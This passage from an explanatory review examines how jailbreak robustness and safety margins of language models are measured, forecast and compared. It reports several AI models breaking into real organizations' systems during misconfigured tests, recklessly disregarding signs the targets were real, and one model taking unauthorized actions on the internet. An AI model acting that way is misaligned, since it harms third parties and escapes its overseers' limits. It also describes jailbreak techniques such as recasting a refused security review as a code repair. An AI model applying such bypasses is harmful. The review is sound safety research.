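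The next step is to estimate how many people would make that effort. Suppose 200 people a year want a model's help with an attack, and its help would raise each person's chance of carrying one out by half a percentage point. Without safeguards, the model would add one attack a year. If only 5% of those people had the skill and patience to get past the safeguards, it would add one attack every 20 years. A red team can measure how long a jailbreak takes, but it can't measure what share of these people would manage one, because its own members have the skill and are paid to keep trying.

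Real attackers might also spend far longer than any test lasts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests compensating by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenses or a version of the system with looser filters. It also recommends that the red team be separate from the people who built the defenses, to avoid shared blind spots. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how many extra hours of attack each advantage replaces. The paper acknowledges that linking the difficulty of an attack to overall risk needs more research.

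### Judging a jailbreak once someone has found it

Governments may also have to decide how serious a jailbreak is. On June 12, 2026, the White House imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported that officials suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to try to resolve the dispute.

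After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic said that the episode had shown the industry's lack of a consistent way to assess jailbreaks, according to Quartz (2026). The company was working on a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic later published an early draft for cyber jailbreaks, which it had developed with feedback from industry partners and the government. It adds up scores for four properties to place a jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 4:

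- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The last two properties separate the effort of using a jailbreak from the effort of finding it. The Institute's seven hours mostly measure the effort of finding it. A confidential jailbreak that took months of specialist work gets the lowest score for availability, while a public one gets the highest, even if it was just as hard to find.

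The scale also measures harm against what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would be severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate 0. Hours and dollars of attack effort don't reflect this difference. (Anthropic also uses the term "safety margin" in a different sense, for the harmless and low-risk requests that its filters block as a precaution.)

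CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the US government finalized a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 but did not release it.

### When one search serves many attackers

Expert hours are a less stable measure when software can search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs computing time and queries more than expertise. FAR.AI's random search also needed no expert to choose the combinations. As these tools get cheaper, breaking an unchanged system costs less, so a result in hours or dollars should include the date of the test.

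The average effort can also be misleading when many people are searching. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes 70 hours on average, and success is equally likely in every hour. If 100 people search independently, the first success comes after 42 minutes on average. If that person publishes the jailbreak, everyone else can find it with almost no effort. In the example of the 200 would-be attackers, far more than 5% might then get past the safeguards, and the expected harm could approach one attack a year again.

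An attacker can also switch to a weaker system. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough for the task, the extra hours and dollars needed to break Fable 5 offer little protection. The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can still give governments and companies time to prepare, because other developers need a while to build equally capable models cheaply.

How long a published jailbreak keeps working depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts its own model can add a filter or retrain it after learning of the jailbreak, and attackers then have to search for another. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

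## Whether the measures predict failures after release

Developers measure a safety margin before release to find out how a model will behave once the public can use it. The evidence that a measure can do this comes in four strengths. From weakest to strongest, the measure may:

- agree with the attack that its inventors used to build it
- agree with independently sampled answers, scored by a different judge
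- predict the behavior of models that played no part in building it
- predict failures in use

The evidence for the refusal–affirmation gap is mostly of the weakest kind, because Li and Liu tested it largely with text they had designed to close the gap. Harmful reachability agrees with independent samples and a different judge, at least as a rough ranking of prompts. Forecasts of ASR@N have correctly predicted the results of further attempts, but only with the same model and attack. The Refusal Alignment Score ranked 18 held-out variants fairly well, but all came from the three model families that Huang and colleagues had used for calibration. Among measures of the smallest change, VISAGE was tested on fine-tuned models, but only two. Expert hours and dollars are measured on the deployed product, so they require less extrapolation, but they still describe a test rather than ordinary use.

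None of the six measures has a record of predicting failures after release. Such a record would be hard to build, because only the company that runs a model can see all its conversations, and the jailbreaks that become public are a skewed sample.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) came closest to forecasting behavior in deployment. A safety test typically has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, so behavior too rare to appear in the test can still occur after release.

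Jones and colleagues started with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. (Harmful reachability is an elicitation probability for harmful answers of a limited length.) Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger batch will usually include some with even higher ones. They therefore tried to predict how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

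Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The highest probability among *n* queries should then be somewhere near *Q*(*n*). A test with 1,000 queries gives a direct estimate of *Q*(100) but not of *Q*(100,000). To get the second number, Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample:

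1. Convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, work out *S*(ψ), the share of queries that score at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points: log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores.
4. Find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/*n*, and convert it back into a probability.

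The result is

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=\exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right)$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before *b*, which doesn't follow from its equation for the line.) Under this formula, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern for repeated attempts.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. −log *Q* then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, it reaches 6.1 at 10,000 queries (a probability of 0.2%) and 4.1 at 100,000 (1.7%). The worst of 1,000 queries would need about 10,000 samples to produce a harmful answer, while the worst of 100,000 would need only about 60.

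The straight line is an assumption that holds if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the largest values of big samples tend towards under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel informally, by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training. The best way to test the assumption is to check whether the forecasts come true.

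They used the extrapolated values to forecast three kinds of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once.

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

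### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most experiments, the unwanted behavior was one specific harmful sentence per topic, because they could calculate its probability without sampling answers. They then used small batches of queries to forecast the risk in much larger ones.

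For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the small batch, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log *p*. This baseline extrapolates from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones. The table shows the paper's average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
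|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 250 |
| Behavior frequency | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 300 |

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all batch sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Those errors mostly involve tiny probabilities, and the forecasts for worst-query risk were off by less than two percentage points on average.

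The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the extreme-value method overestimates the risk more often than not. Its overestimates tended to be larger for longer forecasts.

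A smaller experiment came closer to a real jailbreak test. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key technical term. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But the probabilities were much larger here, which leaves less room for large ratios, and the average error was still 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

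### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool of machine-written queries. The "deployment" was therefore a larger held-out sample, not a record of what users did. The results are good evidence about unseen queries of the same kind, but they don't show that the method predicts failures in use.

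The method also assumes that attackers don't adapt. If someone publishes a jailbreak that raises the elicitation probability of many requests to 50%, a line fitted to earlier queries won't predict the resulting failures, however many queries the developer tested. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest updating the forecasts during deployment as new queries come in.

The longest forecasts were for batches about 1,000 times as large as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would extend the line by a factor of a million, with a slope that depends on only ten queries. The models also date from 2024, and the accuracy figures may not apply to their successors, which have stronger safeguards.

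Later work has improved parts of the method without testing it against real use. Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to their 7,725 paraphrased harmful queries, with 30% as the test set and 70% as the simulated deployment. They concluded that they could use estimates for individual queries to model the risk on unseen ones. But the simulated deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. They also split the paraphrases at random, and each request had 25 of them, so almost every request must have appeared in both sets, which made the test easier than one on new requests would be.

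*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more precise way to estimate small probabilities, which could improve the inputs to the forecasts. OpenAI estimates how common certain behaviors will be by running a model on prompts that resemble real use, but these estimates become less precise as the behaviors get rarer. Deliberately searching for bad prompts finds rare failures but doesn't show how often users would encounter them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that uses only a model's answers to estimate how often such failures occur for a stated distribution of prompts. The estimate's relevance to real use depends on how realistic that distribution is.

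### When harmless context changes the margin

Even if the requests stay the same after release, the text around them may change. Businesses and users give models system prompts that set a role or tone, and a test usually covers only the default system prompt.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026) describes a test of three kinds of attack on seven open models. Researchers prepared the attacks against the models in their default setting, and sent the same attack texts to the same models under five other system prompts. Each prompt gave the model a personality trait, such as conscientiousness, and none concerned safety. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%.

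At least one of the five personalities raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, but the size of the shifts is a stronger finding than this count. If the default were just one of six interchangeable settings, it would have the highest rate about one time in six, so another setting would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. However, the researchers had tuned the attacks against the default, so one might have expected it to have the highest rate more often.

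A developer can't correct for context with a fixed allowance, because the same personality had different effects with different attacks. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised the success rate by 56 percentage points with one attack, by 4 with another and not at all with the third. The researchers also tried 15 role prompts of the kind that users share. The attack succeeded 14% of the time in the default setting, and the role prompts changed this by between −10 and +50 points.

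Harmful requests made without an attack never succeeded under the default setting or any of the five personalities. Counting refusals would therefore not have revealed the large differences in margin between these settings. The models were small and several were years old, so current commercial systems may vary less. But the result undermines any forecast based on a single system prompt.

### The model and the product around it

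Released products can also have filters that the tests leave out, and these usually make attacks less successful. Filtering the replies cut the average success rate of Li and Liu's combined attack from 76.9% to 17.5%.

Neither number is a reliable forecast for a product. Li and Liu designed their text to overcome refusals, not to get past the filter, so an attacker who adapted to both would probably do better than 17.5%. But their judge was lenient, so some of the replies that got through may have been harmless.

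Filters can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time on one model and 20% on another. If the first model runs behind a filter that stops 95% of the successful attacks and the second has no filter, the attack succeeds 4% of the time on the first product and 20% on the second. The gap, harmful reachability and the position of an activation all describe the model without its filter, so they would not show this reversal. They are more relevant to open-weight models that people run without a filter.

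### Claude Fable 5 before and after its launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's staff, outside groups and the US and UK governments had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

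Almost immediately, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots of answers on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It agreed that the hacker had got the model to continue after refusals, but said that this did not disable the separate filters that guard against the worst misuse.

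If that account is right, the hacker overcame refusals without getting a seriously harmful answer. Anthropic had the usage records to check this, but it also had an interest in the outcome, and the screenshots alone aren't enough to confirm or refute the account.

Amazon researchers found the bypass that led the US government to act. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the account of Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the researchers' findings. Fable 5 refused to examine a piece of code for security flaws but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code, which required finding the flaws. The safety margin was tiny when measured as the smallest rewording that ends a refusal.

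The harm was apparently small too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Moussouris argued that defenders need this kind of help and that blocking it would only make the model less useful for defense.

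Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard, and a measure can't predict failures in use until someone defines them. Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's filters should block, so at least one reply was a failure by that standard. On the company's draft severity scale, however, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools rates 0. The government considered the finding serious enough to restrict the model.

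Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1 with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more ordinary coding tasks by mistake. On June 30, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI tested the model in June and July and found none among its 1,500 combinations of techniques either. Since Fable 5 was offline from June 12 to July 1, much of FAR.AI's testing probably covered the version with the new filter rather than the earlier one that the Amazon researchers had bypassed.

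These results don't conflict. The tests looked for a technique that works on most harmful requests, and the Amazon researchers found one that worked on a narrow kind of task. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI warns that its result does not certify safety and says that it held some attacks back. The prediction that universal jailbreaks would be hard to find held up for at least the first few weeks, but it did not help anyone foresee the event that took the model offline.

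Other counts of jailbreaks also indicate that Fable 5 was better defended than earlier models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, an AI security firm, tested jailbreaks it already knew and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short. Fable 5 also did better than Opus 4.8 in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*.

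But known jailbreaks are the easiest for a developer to block, so a fall from 130 to 11 may exaggerate how much harder it has become to find a new one. In the red-team study, fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

News coverage is an even worse guide, because a powerful new model attracts more attackers and press than an older one and so may have more publicly reported jailbreaks even if it is better defended. To test whether a measure predicts failures, researchers would need to record the margins of many systems before release and then count each system's harmful answers per million conversations, using the same judge for all of them.

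A clean test result can also go out of date quickly. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026, after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers had found no universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's defenses, although they had found narrower ones. These tests measured resistance to the attacks known at the time. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute introduced its automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

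### Failures that begin without a refusal

All six measures treat refusal as the safe outcome and estimate how far the model is from giving a harmful answer. But an AI agent, which uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can do harm without first refusing a request.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Each task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

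The models had been assigned to break in, so they had no harmful request to refuse. They also ran without the filters that protect the released versions, as is normal in such tests. Even a model with a very large margin on harmful requests could have done the same. The safe behavior would have been to stop when they saw signs that the target was real. In its September 2026 assessment of four incidents, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted such signs and pursued their tasks recklessly.

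This kind of failure can also happen without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would have an 81% chance of containing no incidents. The rate also depends on how often the faulty setup put a real target within reach, so it isn't an elicitation probability.

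The refusal–affirmation gap and the refusal direction can't measure the distance to such a failure, since both depend on how a model processes requests it should refuse. Elicitation probabilities are easier to apply here, because they need only a judge that recognizes the unwanted behavior. Jones and colleagues applied them to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's own weights elsewhere. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts for various jobs and personalities, and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice.

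The extreme-value method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. Its advantage was modest on the questions that matter most to a developer, where no system prompt in the small test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. Its error there was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline. A model's choice on a written question may also differ from what it does in the middle of a task.

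Long tasks also give rare behavior more chances to appear. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful action, the whole task has about a 1% chance. Real steps aren't independent, because a model that has mistaken a real system for a simulation will probably carry the mistake forward. The margin for this kind of failure could instead be the amount of evidence needed to make the model stop. Testers could place increasingly obvious signs of a real target in a sealed environment and record the point at which the model stops attacking.

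## Whether the measures can be compared across models

A measure can track one model's failures well and still rank two models in the wrong order. In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues explained when comparing attack success rates is justified. Their argument applies to any measure of a safety margin.

### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate (ASR) is the result of one experiment. Anyone who uses it to conclude that one model is safer than another is treating it as an estimate of the probability that attacks of a certain kind succeed on requests of a certain kind. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers should define this probability with a threat model. The threat model states which answers count as harmful, which requests attackers are likely to make, and what conditions those attackers work under, including what they know about the target.

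Comparing two success rates requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would lack this coherence, however many patients took part. The comparison also requires measurement validity, meaning that each success rate is a good estimate of its probability.

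One published comparison used two success rates that measured different things. A method called generation exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama-2-13B, against 31% for an older gradient-based search. But generation exploitation sampled 392 answers per request, eight at each of 49 decoding settings, and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while the gradient-based search got a single answer. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 answers is harmful is 98%.

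Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the decoding settings mattered. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at every setting, using two Llama 2 chat models. The share of individual answers judged harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with temperature.

Both results can hold because a higher temperature spreads the same average risk over more requests, and repeated attempts then break more of them.

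Repeating a request unchanged can succeed nearly as often as an elaborate attack. Llama-2-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of 160 unaltered requests when each was sent 50 times at temperature 2. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. It also counted the best of about 50 attempts, but used a different judge.

Those 160 requests also have a validity problem, because many are harmless and a model that gives useful answers to them is still scored as unsafe. One is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline, and answering the other two clearly wouldn't break it.

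### Judges that err differently on different models

Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Let *p* be the true share of harmful answers, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The expected success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=t\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both answer harmfully half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rate is 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. It catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

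Unequal errors can also reverse a ranking, as Nguyen and colleagues point out for comparisons between attacks. With the error rates above, suppose the first model's true rate is 60% and the second's is 45%. Their measured rates would be 52% and 57%, so the less safe model would look safer.

Some models' replies are harder to judge than others'. For example, Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of giving safe replies that two judges often mistook for harmful answers, an error they rarely made with other models.

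*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) audits judges on a larger scale. People labeled 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, and the paper tests four widely used judges against those labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy depended on the model, the attack and the topic.

Judges should be right more often in an ordinary test than in this audit, which covered only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful and so left out most plain refusals, which are easy to score. But a success rate is a count of flagged replies, so mistakes among them matter, especially when real successes are rare. Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge missed,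 so a model whose style hides harm from the judge would still look safer than it is.

The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. On the same replies, Biroli's stricter judge raised the mean effective barrier of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model from 3.07 to 6.53, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter model only from 4.40 to 6.07. The larger model therefore ranked as safer under the more lenient judge but less safe under the stricter one.

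### What stays fixed and what changes with the model

The table applies the two conditions to attack success rates and to the six measures of the safety margin.

| Measure | What the tester can hold fixed | What changes with the model | Can it rank different models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Requests, attack, number of attempts, judge | The judge's error rates; the attack, if the tester builds it for each model | Yes, if the judge's errors are known for each model |
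| Smallest change that ends a refusal | Requests, kind of change | Which requests the model refuses to begin with; size of its activations and weights | Yes for identical rewordings; only roughly for internal noise |
| Refusal–affirmation gap | Requests, formula | Tokenizer, word lists, scale of the logits | No |
| Harmful reachability | Requests, tree settings, judge | Probability that the tree leaves out; amount of text in eight tokens; judge's errors | Only when differences are large |
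| Attempts to a jailbreak | Requests, query budget, judge | Strength of the noise in Biroli's tests; false alarms, which add up over attempts | Yes for identical changes to the text; no for the published barriers |
| Refusal Alignment Score | Prompts, formula | Refusal directions, layers, calibration | Only within a model family |
| Cost of breaking a deployed system | Pool of attacks, requests, pass mark, judge | Price per query; judge's errors | Yes, for that pool of attacks |

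The refusal–affirmation gap is the least comparable measure across models, and Li and Liu advise using it only within one model. When two models use different tokenizers, the same list of refusing words can cover nearly all of one model's refusals and miss many of the other's.

The Refusal Alignment Score can't distinguish between official models, because each gets 97.7 by definition. It therefore doesn't reflect the difference Huang and colleagues measured between the official Llama model, which answered 10.6% of harmful requests, and the official Qwen model, which answered 23.6%.

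Among the 18 test variants, the score agreed with the measured success rates on 40 of 45 pairs within a family (89%) and 87 of 108 pairs from different families (81%). The cross-family figure is respectable, but many of those pairs are probably as easy to rank as the Gemma pairs that match an ordinary variant with a deliberately weakened one. Scores also depend on which families are in the calibration, so adding a fourth family could change the scores of existing models without anyone retesting them.

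The choice of requests can bias measures of the smallest change. Testers usually start with requests that the model refuses, and a less cautious model refuses fewer requests. Leaving out the ones it answers straight away, where its margin is zero, raises its average. A fair comparison would either include those requests as zeros or use only requests that both models refuse.

### Llama against Qwen

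The chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are among the few models that several of these studies tested. Three of the published results each support a different conclusion about which is safer.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reachability, highest over 18 templates | 0.144 | 0.907 | Llama |
| Success rate of Li and Liu's combined attack | 83.8% | 82.9% | Neither |
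| Mean effective barrier | 2.75 | 4.40 | Qwen |

Chance doesn't explain the disagreement. The difference between the barriers is almost seven times its standard error, and the difference in harmful reachability is very large. But the 0.9-point difference in success rates could easily be due to chance with 520 requests.

The effective barriers don't compare the models' safety, because Biroli set the random noise separately for each model, adjusting it until the typical request had a 1% to 5% chance of breaking on each attempt. A 5% chance corresponds to an effective barrier of 3.0 and a 1% chance to 4.6, so the adjustment pushes every model's typical barrier towards this range. Qwen's typical barrier is 4.40, near the top of the range, and Llama's is 2.75, just below the bottom. Much of the difference may come from where the adjustment happened to stop.

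Small changes in the noise strength had a large effect on Llama's measured barrier. At a strength of 0.013, at least half the requests never broke in the calibration runs. At 0.017, the median request broke 18% of the time, a barrier of 1.7. The published figure comes from a strength of 0.015. In a separate test on the smaller Qwen model, raising the noise from 0.024 to 0.076 cut the mean barrier from 6.77 to 3.18, more than twice the difference between Llama and Qwen.

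Biroli had good reason to adjust the noise, because the vectors that represent tokens can be up to ten times larger in one model family than in another, so equal noise would disturb some models far more than others. But setting the noise by how often a model breaks removes most of the difference in safety that a comparison should measure. A more informative measure would be the strength of noise needed to reach a given break rate, divided by the typical size of the model's token vectors.

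Li and Liu searched for their eight additions separately in each family, using its smallest model, so Llama and Qwen faced different attack texts. The comparison is still coherent if the threat model is an attacker who spends a couple of minutes tailoring an attack to each family. By that comparison, the models did about equally badly.

The tie disappears when each attack gets only one attempt. Li and Liu report six single attacks, including two of their own, and all six succeeded more often against Llama than against Qwen. The fairest comparison uses the same fixed agreeing phrase for both models, which succeeded on 37.5% of requests to Llama and 23.5% of requests to Qwen. Pooling eight attempts raised the attack success rate above 80% for both models and hid this difference.

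The templates used by Kapoor and colleagues had the opposite effect, but Qwen again looked safer under their adaptive attacks. TAP found a jailbreak in 57.0% of runs against Llama and 33.3% against Qwen, and PAIR found one in 56.9% against Llama and 20.3% against Qwen. Part of this difference may come from the attackers, because in the PAIR runs each model rewrote the requests used against itself, so a model that is bad at writing jailbreaks would have looked safer.

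Each of the three results in the table comes from a different judge. Kapoor and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B itself to label the endpoints of the trees, and Li and Liu used a version of it without the usual refusals. Li and Liu's judge agreed with a second judge, from Google, more on Qwen's replies (0.62) than on Llama's (0.56), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That difference is too small to explain much, but nobody has checked whether the tree labels have a similar bias.

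The template result doesn't depend only on the tree labels, though. The templates' success rates, 100% on Qwen and 76.7% on Llama, came from sampled answers and a separate judge. Llama probably does resist these templates better than Qwen, even if the tree labels overstate the difference.

The reachability figures come from 100 requests in one public collection, and the combined attack used 520 from another. The barrier tests used 400 requests from the second collection for Qwen but 100 for Llama. A model can refuse more readily on some topics than on others, so a different mix of topics could change any of these results.

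If we set the barriers aside, the remaining evidence follows a rough pattern. Llama did better against familiar templates, and it answered fewer plain requests in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Qwen did better against added text and adaptive rewriting. This is only suggestive, since each study covered a few attacks and used its own requests and judge. If the pattern is real, which model is safer depends on the attacker.

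Harmful reachability and success rates can both be accurate and still rank the two models differently, because they measure vulnerability to different attacks. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the models are equally safe or that these are poor measures. To find out how much of it comes from the measures themselves, researchers would have to apply all the measures to both models with the same requests, the same attacks and a judge whose errors they had checked on each model.

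### Comparisons that hold up best

Versions of one model are much easier to compare, because the tokenizer and the size of the activations usually stay about the same. Biroli used the same noise and judge for both versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found that chat training raised the mean barrier from 0.72 to 4.40. The version without chat training was tested with fewer requests and fewer attempts, and the judge may have found its less orderly replies harder to score, but neither difference seems likely to explain so large a change. The 4.40 is therefore good evidence of what chat training did to Qwen, though it is almost no evidence of how Qwen's safety compares with Llama's.

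A frozen protocol can overstate a model's resistance if developers train against it. Li and Liu trained two models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, to resist four of their eight additions. A test that reused only those four would presumably have shown both models improving. But on the smaller model, the four additions left out of training still succeeded 63.8% of the time, and a fresh search produced new ones that succeeded 56.2% of the time. On the larger model, these figures were 1.5% and 0%. Only tests with additions not used in training could show that the larger model's resistance was more general. Testers should therefore keep the requests, the query budget and the judge the same but run the search for attacks again on each version.

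Comparisons between companies are most reliable when the tester runs the same attacks on every system and states the cost. The leaderboard by Timm and colleagues comes closest to this. Its 95% intervals for the share of random combinations that were universal jailbreaks are roughly 5% to 8% for Grok 4.5 and 1% to 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck in drawing the combinations.

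The dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak depends on both the model's resistance and the price of running the tests. It was 4.8 times as high for Gemini ($278) as for Grok ($58). Gemini's smaller number of successes (18 against 63) accounts for a factor of 3.5, and the higher cost of running the tests on it accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4. If Google halved its prices, Gemini would be cheaper to break but no less resistant. The number of successes is therefore a better measure for a developer comparing defenses, though the dollar cost matters to an attacker on a budget.

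Even identical attacks may test some systems harder than others. Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques because companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely. A company that has studied the same public sources may have prepared for these techniques without being better defended against new ones.

The leaderboard also can't show how often the judge misses harmful answers from Claude or GPT models, because the human reviewers had no successful attacks on those models to check. The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore rest on the assumption that the judge recognizes harm from Claude and GPT models about as well as from the weaker systems.

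### Success rates as a common currency

Despite these problems, success rates have a practical advantage over most of the alternatives, such as measurements taken inside the network. Anyone who can send a request and read the answer can measure a success rate, whatever the model's tokenizer or internal structure, and whether or not its weights are public. A success rate also measures how often the model gives a harmful answer, which is what people want to prevent.

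The main support for the other measures is that they agree with success rates. Huang and colleagues need success rates to calibrate their score, and Kapoor and colleagues checked their trees against the share of harmful answers in a sample. A tester who distrusts success rates therefore has little reason to trust the other measures.

Known judge errors can also be corrected. Solving the earlier formula for the true share of harmful answers gives

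$$p=\frac{\text{ASR}-f}{t-f}$$

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its judges missed 16.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates applied to every system, one that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured harmful-answer rate of 38%, and one that always did would have a measured rate of 84%. A measured rate of 50% would correspond to a true rate of about 26%.

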